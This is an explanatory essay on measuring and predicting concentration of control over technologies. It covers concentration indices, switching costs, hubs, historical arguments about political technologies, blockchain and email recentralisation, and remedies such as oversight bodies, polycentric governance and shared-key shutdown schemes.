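Competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. Under its current guidelines, the US Department of Justice regards a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. A merger between competitors that exceeds both figures is presumed illegal (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so the rule is a numerical presumption in favour of decentralisation. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, since the 2010 guidelines had set them at 2,500 and 200. The stricter figures date from 2023 and remained in force after a change of government. Wohlleben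 (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that guidelines work best when they are stable. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, still relies on the 2023 guidelines.

The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half of something. With the shares in order from largest to smallest, it is

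N = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k > 50.

A threshold of half suits Bitcoin because anyone with more than half of the network's computing power could spend the same coins twice. But in *SoK*, a later survey of ways to measure blockchain decentralisation, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) point out that the relevant share for halting Ethereum is a third. For the payment network, N is 2 because it takes two companies to pass a change. Withholding 50 per cent of the votes is enough to block one, so Ash can do that alone.

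The Banzhaf index measures how often each holder's vote makes the difference. List every group with enough votes to win, and count the groups that would lose without holder i. If that count is cᵢ, the holder's share of the voting power is

Bᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Three groups can change the payment network's rules: Ash and Birch with 99 per cent of the votes, Ash and Cedar with 51 per cent, and all three companies together. Ash is essential to all three groups, Birch only to the first and Cedar only to the second. Counting the groups to which each company is essential gives 3, 1 and 1, so Ash has 60 per cent of the voting power. Birch and Cedar have 20 per cent each, although Birch has 49 per cent of the votes and Cedar has 1 per cent.

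In 1965 John Banzhaf, a lawyer, used this reasoning to attack the voting system of the county board in Nassau, New York. One member had 21 of the board's 115 votes, and a decision needed 58. Adding those 21 votes could never turn a losing side into a winning one, so the member had no voting power.

The measures come apart further if one of the companies buys Cedar:

| Holders' shares (%) | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Share of voting power (%) |
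|---|---|---|---|
| Ash 50, Birch 49, Cedar 1 | 4,902 | 2 | 60, 20, 20 |
| Ash buys Cedar: 51, 49 | 5,002 | 1 | 100, 0 |
| Birch buys Cedar: 50, 50 | 5,000 | 2 | 50, 50 |

The HHI is almost the same after either purchase, but if Ash buys Cedar it can change the rules alone, whereas if Birch buys Cedar each remaining company has a veto. A merger of holders with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, which is 100 for Ash's purchase and 98 for Birch's. The American presumption requires an increase of more than 100, so it would not apply even to the purchase that gave Ash complete control. The authorities could still object on other grounds, and the index was designed for market shares, not votes. But anyone who measured control by the HHI alone would miss the most important change that could happen to this network.

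Measured concentration also depends on how you define the market. A company with 10 per cent of all medical sensor sales might make the only sensor that fits a particular ventilator, so a hospital with that ventilator faces a monopoly.

The Nakamoto coefficient depends only on the largest holders' shares. It would also be 2 if two holders had 26 and 25 per cent and 49 others had 1 per cent each, though the HHI would be only 1,350. You also can't tell from the coefficient that every winning group in the payment network includes Ash.

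The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If Ash and Cedar were rivals who never voted together, Cedar would have no power and Ash would need Birch to pass anything. The index is also of little use where nobody votes, as when a supplier sets a price.

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the evaluator is careless about whom to include. Ovezik and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, for Bitcoin holdings over time. The coefficient for the 1,000 richest holders tended to fall as the coefficient for all holders rose, with a correlation of −0.93. An evaluator who picks the group after seeing the results could therefore report either trend. Inequality also differs from concentration. Two suppliers that split a market equally have a Gini coefficient of zero, although the market is highly concentrated.

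### Exit and the cost of switching

None of these measures accounts for how hard it is to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. A supplier whose customers can do neither has a great deal of power over them, whatever its market share.

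Switching cost is everything that a customer loses by moving. Nottingham includes time, expertise, lost features and the effort of coordinating with others. Suppose a rival offers the same service for P a year, switching costs S once, and the customer plans ahead for T years. Ignoring interest, the present supplier can charge up to

P + S/T

a year before leaving is worthwhile. Take a market with ten equal suppliers of hospital records, which has an HHI of only 1,000. If a rival charges $100,000 a year, and moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $150,000, then over five years the present supplier can charge up to $130,000. The market is unconcentrated by the American standard, yet every hospital in it is exposed to a price 30 per cent above a rival's.

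Suppliers competing for new customers may offer discounts large enough to offset the higher prices they charge once those customers find it hard to leave. But a discount doesn't protect a hospital from a supplier that later reads its records or suspends its account. For those powers, the time it takes to switch may also matter more than the price. A hospital that needs six months to move can't protect itself by leaving if its supplier can cut it off in a day. It might do better to pay for two suppliers at once, if it can.

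European competition law considers more than market share when judging whether a company is dominant. According to Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines What Businesses Need To Know Now*, the guidelines the European Commission adopted in September 2026 treat a market share below 40 per cent as only a soft indication that a company is not dominant. Switching costs, customers' dependence and barriers to new competitors can still support a finding of dominance.

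Hirschman noticed a drawback of easy exit in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed inefficient although lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining to the railway, which could survive their departure because the government covered its losses. Exit pushes a supplier to improve only if losing customers harms it financially. The customers who stay may be worse off, because those most likely to demand better service have left.

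### Hubs that can watch or cut off

Customers may be free to change suppliers even when every supplier depends on the same hub. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that international networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that governments with authority over a hub can use it against others. Such governments can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others its use (the "chokepoint effect").

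One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. Governments that could give SWIFT legal orders had the power to cut these banks off, and the banks' shares in SWIFT did not help them. Measuring ownership would miss this power and suggest that control is widely spread, because SWIFT belongs to its thousands of member banks.

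A simple way to look for a hub is to imagine removing one participant and count the connections that the others would lose. Ten banks that can reach each other only through a central service form 45 pairs, and all 45 lose contact if the service fails or shuts them out. If the same banks were linked directly, removing any one of them would leave the other nine in full contact. Farrell and Newman argue that a government can use a hub as a political weapon only if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions able to exploit it, such as an agency that can demand records or enforce sanctions.

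A government's power over a hub can weaken with use, because each time it shuts somebody out, other countries have more reason to build a route around the hub. Until they do, the hub's importance has little to do with its size. For example, a company that earns a tiny share of an industry's revenue may supply the one part that nobody else can make.

### Mistakes that make control look more spread than it is

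The simplest mistake is to count machines instead of owners. Pournaras (2020) points out in *Decentralization in Digital Societies* that software for analysing huge data sets splits the work among many computers, and that people call this processing distributed or decentralised. But the people who supplied the data have no control over the data centres that house those computers.

Evaluators also count accounts or companies as independent when they share an owner. Ovezik and colleagues found that most of the blockchain studies they reviewed did not try to group accounts belonging to the same person or company, and so probably overestimated decentralisation. Acquisitions also put separate names under one owner, as when the company BIT Mining bought BTC.com, a group of Bitcoin miners who pool their computing power. If ten suppliers each have a tenth of a market, the HHI is 1,000 and the Nakamoto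 coefficient is 6. If one investor controls four of them, the true figures are 2,200 and 3.

It can be hard to decide what counts as one holder. Ovezik and colleagues treat a mining pool as a single organisation, but its members can take their machines elsewhere. The operator could misuse the members' combined computing power until they noticed and left. So a pool is close to a single holder for an attack that takes an hour, but much less so for one that takes a month.

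Suppliers can be independent in one respect but not in another. If ten companies in the same country compete on price, an evaluator should count ten holders of the power to set prices. But if their government can order all of them to stop serving a foreign customer, the evaluator should count one holder of the power to cut that customer off. The evaluator therefore needs to group the companies separately for each column of the table.

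The remaining mistake is to measure the layer with the best data, even if control sits in another. Blockchain researchers have mostly studied who creates new blocks and who owns the coins, because anyone can read both from the public ledger. Far fewer have studied who decides on changes to the rules, a decision often made in forums and meetings that leave no such record. A similar mistake is easy to make with the internet. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021), in *Decentralisation*, describe its physical network as decentralised, with many interconnected parts, but companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google have built highly centralised services on top of it. A shopkeeper who sells everything through one of those services would learn almost nothing about who could put her out of business by counting cables and routers.

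## Predict whether control will stay spread

Measuring concentration shows who has control today. In 2010, hobbyists mined Bitcoin on home computers, and anyone measuring control over the network would have found it widely spread. Within a few years, companies with warehouses full of specialised machines had displaced the hobbyists. The fifth step in judging a technology is to predict whether control over it will become concentrated too, because of either the nature of the technology or the economic forces acting on the people who run it.

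### Costly weapons and cheap ones

The novelist George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, because rebels cannot get hold of it, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

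Orwell's best example was the flintlock musket. It worked fairly well and almost any country could make it, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but smugglers could supply them to Boers or Abyssinians fighting for independence. After that, every advance in weapons favoured industrial states. Orwell counted five countries able to fight a large war in 1939 and only three in 1945. Since an atomic bomb took an enormous industrial effort to build, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world, each too strong for its rivals to conquer or its own people to overthrow.

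He allowed for exceptions, and some are major. England was a feudal monarchy in the age of the longbow. The United States, Britain and France all built atomic bombs and remained democracies. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he also failed to foresee the collapse of a super-state. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 while it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

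One problem is that Orwell's rule covers two relationships, one between strong and weak countries and the other between governments and their own people. The bomb widened the gap between countries that had it and countries that didn't. It added much less to the French government's power over French voters, because no government can sensibly use an atomic bomb on its own capital. Anyone who uses the rule should say which relationship they want it to predict.

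Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the police state, but might also have returned the world to barbarism. Bostrom raises the same fear with his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

### Large systems and tools that people run themselves

The American critic Lewis Mumford applied a similar distinction to technology in general in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964). He used "democratic technics" to mean small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy, and that the craftsman or farmer still directs even when using machines. Authoritarian technics organises thousands of people under a central command. He dated its start to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined labourers, soldiers and officials into "human machines" that could build on a scale no village could match.

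These human machines were vulnerable because their parts were people, who could disobey, and a missing link in the chain of command could stop everything. Mumford thought automation was removing this weakness. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a recent version of his argument, the fear of AI soldiers who never refuse an order.

Mumford also tried to explain why people accept such systems. The systems offer everyone food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that few could once enjoy, as long as people ask only for what the system provides and take it in the form it comes in. He called this a "magnificent bribe". People who accept it gain a lot of "power to", but have little say over the things they now depend on.

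Chalmers objects that writers in this tradition romanticise small communities, and so never have to weigh the goods that large systems produce. This is a little unfair to the 1964 essay, where Mumford praises many of those goods and calls his account a warning rather than a prediction. But he gives no way to tell when a large system's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and small systems can be oppressive too, as a workshop can be for an apprentice. His most practical suggestion comes from the astronaut John Glenn, who survived a fault in his capsule's automatic controls by taking over himself. An evaluator can check whether a system's users could also take over if its automatic controls failed.

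Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest whom Mumford partly inspired, described another way people can lose control. As Chalmers explains, Illich thought that some tools first extend what people can do, then change people's surroundings until they cannot manage without the tool. Cars make long journeys easier, so cities spread out, and eventually the shops are too far away to reach on foot. Illich called this a "radical monopoly".

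The measures of concentration in the previous step would not detect a radical monopoly. A country could have twenty competing car makers and a very low HHI, while a resident without a car still couldn't get to work, and breaking up the car makers wouldn't help her. Illich wanted to stop such technologies before they passed a threshold. In *Energy and Equity* he proposed limiting vehicles to 15 miles an hour so that cars would not replace bicycles, though this would also have slowed ambulances. He may have underestimated how far a society can undo a radical monopoly. Dutch cities that had given much of their street space to cars began returning it to cyclists in the 1970s, although the change took decades. An evaluator should therefore ask what will happen to the alternatives once most people have adopted a technology. For example, parents can refuse a school's app only while the school still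 accepts paper forms.

### What it means for a technology to be political

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) separates two claims that writers like Mumford tend to treat as one. The weaker claim is that a particular design can settle a dispute about power, although a different design might have settled it another way. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory in order to replace the skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had replaced those workers.

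A design can shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. Winner cites two people who studied the case and concluded that the machine's inventors did not intend to concentrate the industry. Someone could still have predicted the result by working out how large a farm had to be for the machine to pay for itself.

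The stronger claim is that some technologies bring a political arrangement with them however they are designed. Winner distinguishes technologies that require an arrangement from those that are only "strongly compatible" with one. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, whoever governs the country. Supporters of solar power in the 1970s said it was compatible with local control because it made sense to build it in small, scattered units. But solar panels don't require local control, and companies now build solar farms that cover several square miles.

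He also separates conditions inside a system from those in the society around it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships need somebody in authority even if the workers own them. A ship could need a captain without its country needing a king. But conditions inside a system can spread to the society around it. In the 1970s, critics of plutonium fuel feared that governments trying to prevent theft would use background checks, wiretaps and informers on nuclear workers, and then on ordinary citizens.

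People who claim that a technology requires central control are often those who would hold that control, so the claim deserves careful testing. One working counterexample would refute it. Winner mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories as possible counterexamples to the view that large industry needs a managerial hierarchy, but he doesn't settle whether they succeed.

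### The dispute over Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his most doubtful. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, built about 200 low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses kept them low to stop buses from bringing poor and Black New Yorkers to the public park at Jones Beach.

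Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations Caro had decades later, with an engineer who had worked for Moses and with a regional planner who had measured some of the bridges. American parkways already banned buses and lorries, apparently with one exception near Washington, so Moses didn't need low bridges to keep buses out. Raising them would have been expensive. Ordinary roads and a railway also served Long Island, though Joerges accepts that Moses vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach.

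Some evidence also supports Caro. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that the clearances on Moses's parkway were substantially lower. This makes it more plausible that the low clearances were deliberate, but it doesn't show the motive.

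The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper listed the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field, and Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). Bruno Latour, in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), questioned what it means to say that a bridge "embodies" politics. As Joerges explains Latour's view, an object has power only in combination with other things. A low bridge keeps people from a beach only if they have no car, their bus is too tall to fit under it and no train goes there.

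Moses's motives matter less for predicting where control will settle than how long his bridges lasted. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but if the overpasses are too low, it must also rebuild them before buses can get through. Winner also concludes from his other examples that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, and much less once they have bought equipment and formed habits around it.

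### Evidence from armies and facial recognition

Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested one link between technology and political power in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), using data on the size of 13 great powers' armies from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew substantially in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply far more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could deliver explosives accurately from a distance made mass armies less useful, and armies shrank. The French Revolution made little difference to how many men countries mobilised, although historians often credit it with creating the mass army.

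The study measures the size of armies, not the freedom of citizens, so it can't confirm or refute Orwell directly. But it suggests that the number of people whose cooperation a technology requires may predict the distribution of power better than its price, which Orwell relied on. Railways were among the most expensive and centrally managed technologies of their day, yet they made governments dependent on huge numbers of ordinary men, who could then ask for something in return. Precision weapons reduced that dependence. Orwell's favourite example, the musket, fits both explanations because it was cheap and also useless without many men to fire it.

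Facial recognition reduces a government's dependence on its citizens' goodwill. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. It finds that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

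To test whether the technology worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't affect police budgets. Weather that suited protests led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the government, and became more likely to export.

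These results come from one country that was already an autocracy, so they don't show that facial recognition would turn a democracy into one. Counting unrest from news reports may also miss some protests, since a government that gets better at suppressing protest may get better at suppressing news of it. Even so, the study is a problem for any rule based on price. Facial-recognition software costs almost nothing to copy, but a protester who copied it would gain very little, because the state has the cameras, the police records and the authority to act on a match.

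### Why the gap between rivals widens or closes

In China, unrest led to contracts, the contracts led to better software, and the software helped to suppress unrest. A loop like this can make a powerful actor steadily more powerful. In "Balance of power", Buterin extends his worry about runaway leads in AI to any actor with increasing returns, meaning that doubling its resources more than doubles its progress. He argues that two forces used to limit such leads. Large organisations became clumsy and wasted effort on internal politics (diseconomies of scale), and knowledge spread to rivals as workers changed jobs and competitors copied products.

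A simple model shows how these forces interact. Suppose that two actors start at sizes 1 and 2, and that each year an actor of size x adds 10 per cent of x to the power 1.2:

next year's size = x + 0.1x¹·².

After one year the smaller actor has grown to 1.1 and the larger to 2 + 0.1 × 2¹·², or about 2.23. The ratio between them has risen only slightly, from 2 to 2.03, but after 20 years the larger actor is three times the size of the smaller. The ratio rises faster as time passes because an actor's percentage growth increases with its size. In the twentieth year the larger actor grows by 19 per cent and the smaller by 15 per cent.

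With an exponent of 1, the ratio would stay at 2. Diseconomies of scale would push the exponent below 1, and the gap would close. At 0.8, for example, the ratio would fall to 1.98 in the first year.

To add diffusion, suppose the smaller actor also copies enough each year to gain 2 per cent of the difference between the two sizes, at no loss to the larger:

| Year | Larger actor | Smaller actor, no diffusion | Ratio | Smaller actor, with diffusion | Ratio |
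|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.10 | 2.03 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 6.65 | 2.83 | 2.35 | 3.42 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 31.2 | 10.3 | 3.03 | 15.8 | 1.98 |

A modest amount of copying holds the ratio near 2 for two decades. But the ratio reaches its lowest point around year 12 and then rises, because the advantage of size keeps growing as both actors grow while the rate of copying stays the same. Within a few years after the table ends, the ratio would be back above 2. An evaluator who saw the gap closing in the first ten years could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem was solved.

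These numbers are invented, and real growth slows when a market is full, but the model shows what a forecaster has to estimate. Someone who says that AI's scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers use more compute) will concentrate power is making a claim about the exponent, and still has to estimate how quickly rivals can copy.

Buterin worries mainly that copying has become harder. Anybody who bought a tractor in 1950 could take it apart, so a company that sold its product widely also spread the knowledge of how to make it. A company can now lock its software, or keep it on its own servers and send customers only the results. A billion people may use such a product without learning anything that would help them build or control one, so a large number of users is no evidence that control has spread.

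### Four systems in which control returned to a few

Recentralisation is the return of control to a few people or organisations in a system designed to spread it. Blockchains are among the best-documented cases, because their designers tried hard to prevent it and much of the evidence is public.

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger, and the winner collects a reward. The network adds about 144 blocks a day. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total computing power would win about once every 694 days, and would have a 59 per cent chance of winning nothing in a given year. Small miners have to pay for electricity every month, so they join pools that share the rewards. Bigger pools provide a steadier income. A pool with 1 per cent of the computing power wins 1.4 blocks on an average day, and its daily winnings typically vary by 83 per cent. A pool with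 25 per cent wins 36 blocks, and its winnings typically vary by only 17 per cent.

The need for a steady income drew miners into large pools. DSHR's Blog (2024), by the engineer David Rosenthal, gives economies of scale in mining machines, data centres and electricity as another cause of concentration. Rosenthal had predicted in 2014 that increasing returns to scale would leave such networks with a few large participants, perhaps only one. Ten years later he reported that five or fewer pools had dominated Bitcoin throughout the decade, and that three of them had supplied more than half of the computing power in the previous week. He was right that a few pools would dominate, but none had gained lasting control on its own. When a pool called GHash.io briefly passed half of the network's computing power in 2014, many miners left and the pool promised to stay below 40 per cent.

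Ethereum switched in 2022 from mining to staking, in which people lock up coins as collateral for the right to help run the network. This removed the need for warehouses of machines, but control still became concentrated. Staking alone takes 32 ether, some technical skill and a computer that is always on. The staking service Lido accepts any amount, does the technical work, and gives its customers a token that they can sell or borrow against while their coins stay locked up. The more people hold the token, the easier it is to trade, which attracts more customers. Convenience and this network effect drew people to Lido, much as steady income drew miners to pools.

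Hanna Halaburda (2025) reports in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* that Lido held more than 30 per cent of staked ether for over a year, close to the third that is enough to halt the network. By April 2025 its share had fallen below 30 per cent, so recentralisation can stall or reverse. Lido's share also overstates what any single operator could do, since Lido divides its customers' coins among many separate operators. But if Lido can choose those operators, it is more important than its share suggests.

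Many blockchain projects let people vote on changes to the rules, with one vote for each token they own. Halaburda reports that eight addresses held about half of the voting power in Compound, a lending project. One reason is that most people with a few tokens have little to gain from voting. Reading a technical proposal might take an hour, and ten votes among ten million will almost never change the result.

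The other reason is that anybody with enough money can buy votes. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind the social network Steem, along with its large holding of tokens, and used the tokens to take control of the network. Several cryptocurrency exchanges helped him by voting with tokens that their customers had deposited. Many users left and copied the network under a new name, Hive, which they could do because the software and records were open. Customers of an ordinary company rarely have that option.

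The work of keeping out spam pushed email towards large providers. They see enough mail to recognise spammers quickly, and their filters treat mail as suspect if it comes from a server without an established reputation, which includes most new and small ones. So it became easier to rent an account from a large provider than to run a server and hope that its messages arrived. The large providers can now set rules for everybody else without the agreement of a standards body. One sensible example is Google's requirement, since February 2024, that anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses prove where the messages come from and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent.

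Researchers and journalists write about these systems because control became concentrated again, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often that happens. The cases are better evidence about which forces to look for.

### Warning signs to check in advance

An evaluator can look for most of these forces before a technology is in wide use:

- Large participants have much lower costs. Get prices for taking part at the smallest practical size, at ten times that size and at a thousand times. If the cost per unit is still falling at the top of the range, expect small participants to sell up or join a pool. Plans to train AI models on many scattered computers need the same check.
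- Small participants get paid irregularly. Calculate how long the smallest one would wait for a first payment, and compare that with how often its bills arrive.
- Taking part properly needs constant attention. Ask a few ordinary users to do it for a month, including the updates, the votes and the spam. If they give up, find out whom they would pay to do it for them.
- Somebody could buy control. Work out the price of a controlling share and list who could afford it. Include banks, exchanges and other custodians, who may be able to vote with property that belongs to their customers.
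- Users can't copy what they use. Find out whether a competent rival could rebuild the product from what its customers receive, and whether customers could keep it running if its maker disappeared.
- The safeguard depends on counting people, but the system can only count accounts. Under quadratic voting, which some projects use to limit large holders, 100 tokens in one account give 10 votes. The same tokens divided among 100 accounts give 100 votes.

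The forecast should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "No company will run more than a quarter of the servers in five years' time" can be checked, because it gives a number and a date. "The network will remain decentralised" is too vague, because the network's supporters could claim it whatever happened.

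## Choose an arrangement between one controller and none

If control is forecast to drift into a few hands, people still have to decide how to respond, and they usually have options between one controller and complete dispersal. A government worried about a dominant map company could appoint an inspector, make the company serve its rivals, force it to publish its data, or break it up. Each remedy shifts a different power and fails in a different way, so the sixth step is to match the remedy to the harm.

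### Separate powers and outside oversight

The mildest remedy leaves the controller in place but gives somebody else one of its powers, usually the power to inspect, judge or punish. This mainly addresses abuse, and has few drawbacks beyond the expense of the overseer and some delay. It fails when the controller can choose, defund or ignore the overseer.

*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. The company set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for what users may post, and the board's funding eventually passed $200 million. The board could overrule Facebook on a particular post but could only advise on the rules. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

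Stanger makes the same complaint about a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wants a standards body to test powerful AI models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. Her comparison with Facebook goes too far, because brokers who deal with the public have to join that authority and a government agency must approve its rules. No broker can abolish it or rewrite its rules overnight. Industry money may still make an overseer lenient. An evaluator should find out who appoints any overseer's members, who can cut its budget, and what happens if the controller disobeys it.

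### Polycentric and nested governance

Polycentric governance gives several independent bodies limited, overlapping authority under shared rules. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested a version of it by comparing police forces in American cities such as Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, where reformers wanted to merge small forces into large ones. They found no case in which a large central force did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. Patrol officers need to know their neighbourhood, but laboratory equipment sits idle unless there are enough cases. So a single service can include some tasks that suit many providers and others that suit few.

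Ostrom is better known for her work on shared resources such as fisheries, forests and canals, where whatever one person takes is lost to the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource unless somebody privatised it or a government took control. Ostrom found groups that had managed one for centuries, as well as others that had failed. She tried to identify the particular rules that made the difference, and gave up because successful groups used such different ones. She did find eight broader features that lasting groups tended to share, which she called design principles. In plain words, following the list in Garrido-Merchán, they are:

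1. Everybody knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in line with what they may take.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is, and start small.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
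7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. In a large system, small bodies sit inside larger ones, and each level handles the matters of its own size.

Valencia's water tribunal, the Tribunal de las Aguas, shows most of these at work. It meets every Thursday at noon at the entrance to the city's cathedral. Its judges are the elected heads of eight irrigation communities, and each must own land and farm it personally, according to Cultural Valencia's *Water Court. UNESCO World Heritage Site*. A judge who rations water badly therefore risks his own crops. According to WordDisk's *Water Tribunal of the plain of Valencia*, the judge from the canal in dispute steps aside while the others decide whether the farmer is guilty. If they convict, that judge returns to set the penalty under his own community's bylaws. This keeps a neighbour's possible bias out of the verdict but still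 lets the community's own judge apply its rules to the penalty.

According to the University of Valencia's *Tribunal de les Aigües*, no local or national authority takes part in the tribunal's proceedings. But regional law protects the tribunal and commits the regional government to helping it survive. The tribunal also has the faults of a small community. Labourers and tenants cannot become judges because they own no land, and the tribunal announced its first woman judge only in October 2025.

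The evidence extends beyond one old tribunal, which could have survived by luck. Ostrom's colleagues eventually compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems produced more rice, distributed water more evenly and stayed in better repair than government-run ones. Michael Cox and two co-authors reviewed more than a hundred studies of shared resources and found that about two-thirds supported the design principles. In an experiment with Colombian villagers, people who could talk to each other limited their use of a forest better than people under an official limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. The experiment is mainly evidence against badly enforced rules, since daily inspections might have worked much better.

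Garrido-Merchán wants to apply the principles to AI by having communities hold data, compute and model weights in common. Unlike water, weights can be copied without leaving less for anyone else. But somebody still has to check the data, store it and pay for the chips, and users may leave that work to others. He also warns of "openwashing", in which companies call a restricted product open.

Chalmers prefers to give authority to existing professions. He argues that oncologists should govern the use of AI in cancer medicine because they learn what works by using it, while the state keeps matters such as the security of powerful models' weights. This is a good answer to the harm of lost knowledge but a weaker answer to abuse, because oncologists also have incomes to protect. Valencia's farmers lose their own harvest if they make a bad rule, but when a profession bans a useful tool that threatens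 its jobs, its patients bear most of the loss. Polycentric arrangements also take a lot of time in meetings, and they fail when the people who make the rules don't live with the results.

### Shared keys

A shared key builds a veto into the technology itself. An evaluator can use the k-of-n arithmetic in the third step to decide how many holders must agree, and cryptography can enforce that number. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a hypothetical example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the example, several countries each hold a secret key and regularly use it to sign a message to an AI company's data centres, which keep running only while enough signed messages arrive.

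Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from four of them to keep running. Any six countries, but no fewer, could then halt the data centres by withholding their messages. If the American government seized the company, foreign governments whose citizens had invested in it would have a way to retaliate.

Shared keys are suited to preventing entrenchment and irreversible mistakes, where the main need is to stop one person acting alone. They also cause delay and create a new weakness. In Bostrom's design, anybody who can block the messages can also stop the machines, so a hacker or a broken cable could cause a shutdown that should require six governments. The keys are also useless if the host government can send engineers into the building to remove the switch.

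### Competition law and the duty to serve everyone

Competition authorities increase the number of holders by blocking mergers or breaking companies up. This addresses high prices and can also limit the damage from errors, since a fault at one supplier no longer stops everything. But it sacrifices economies of scale and takes many years in court. A break-up may also do little for customers if they still can't switch suppliers, and it may not last if the companies can recombine. The American government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. Customers could then choose between long-distance carriers, but the seven regional companies that took over local service didn't compete for the same homes, so most households still had only one local supplier. One of the seven bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

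Where a second network would be wasteful, as with railway tracks, a government can instead impose common-carrier duties, which require the owner to serve anybody who pays, on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination. Ownership stays concentrated, but the owner loses the power to pick its customers, which is what makes a chokepoint dangerous. But somebody still has to decide what terms are reasonable, and the owner may quietly give rivals worse service.

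A duty to serve everyone also covers dangerous customers. For AI, Stanger proposes "tiering", in which users would have to prove who and where they are before using a system's most dangerous capabilities, while its other capabilities stayed open to all. She compares this to a driving licence. The exception is sensible, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever decides what counts as dangerous, so there should be a way to appeal their decisions.

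### Portability and interoperability

Portability lets customers take their data with them when they leave. Stanger points out that someone who has spent months correcting one company's AI system cannot move that history to a rival, though they could take a phone number to a new carrier. In the earlier hospital example, if portable records cut the cost of moving from $150,000 to $50,000, the most a supplier could charge would fall from $130,000 to $110,000 a year. European rules on switching cloud providers follow similar reasoning.

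Interoperability lets people leave a service and still reach those who use it. People who change phone company can still call their friends, but leaving a social network usually means losing touch with the people on it. Shared technical standards fix this, but a change to the service may then need the agreement of every company that connects to it.

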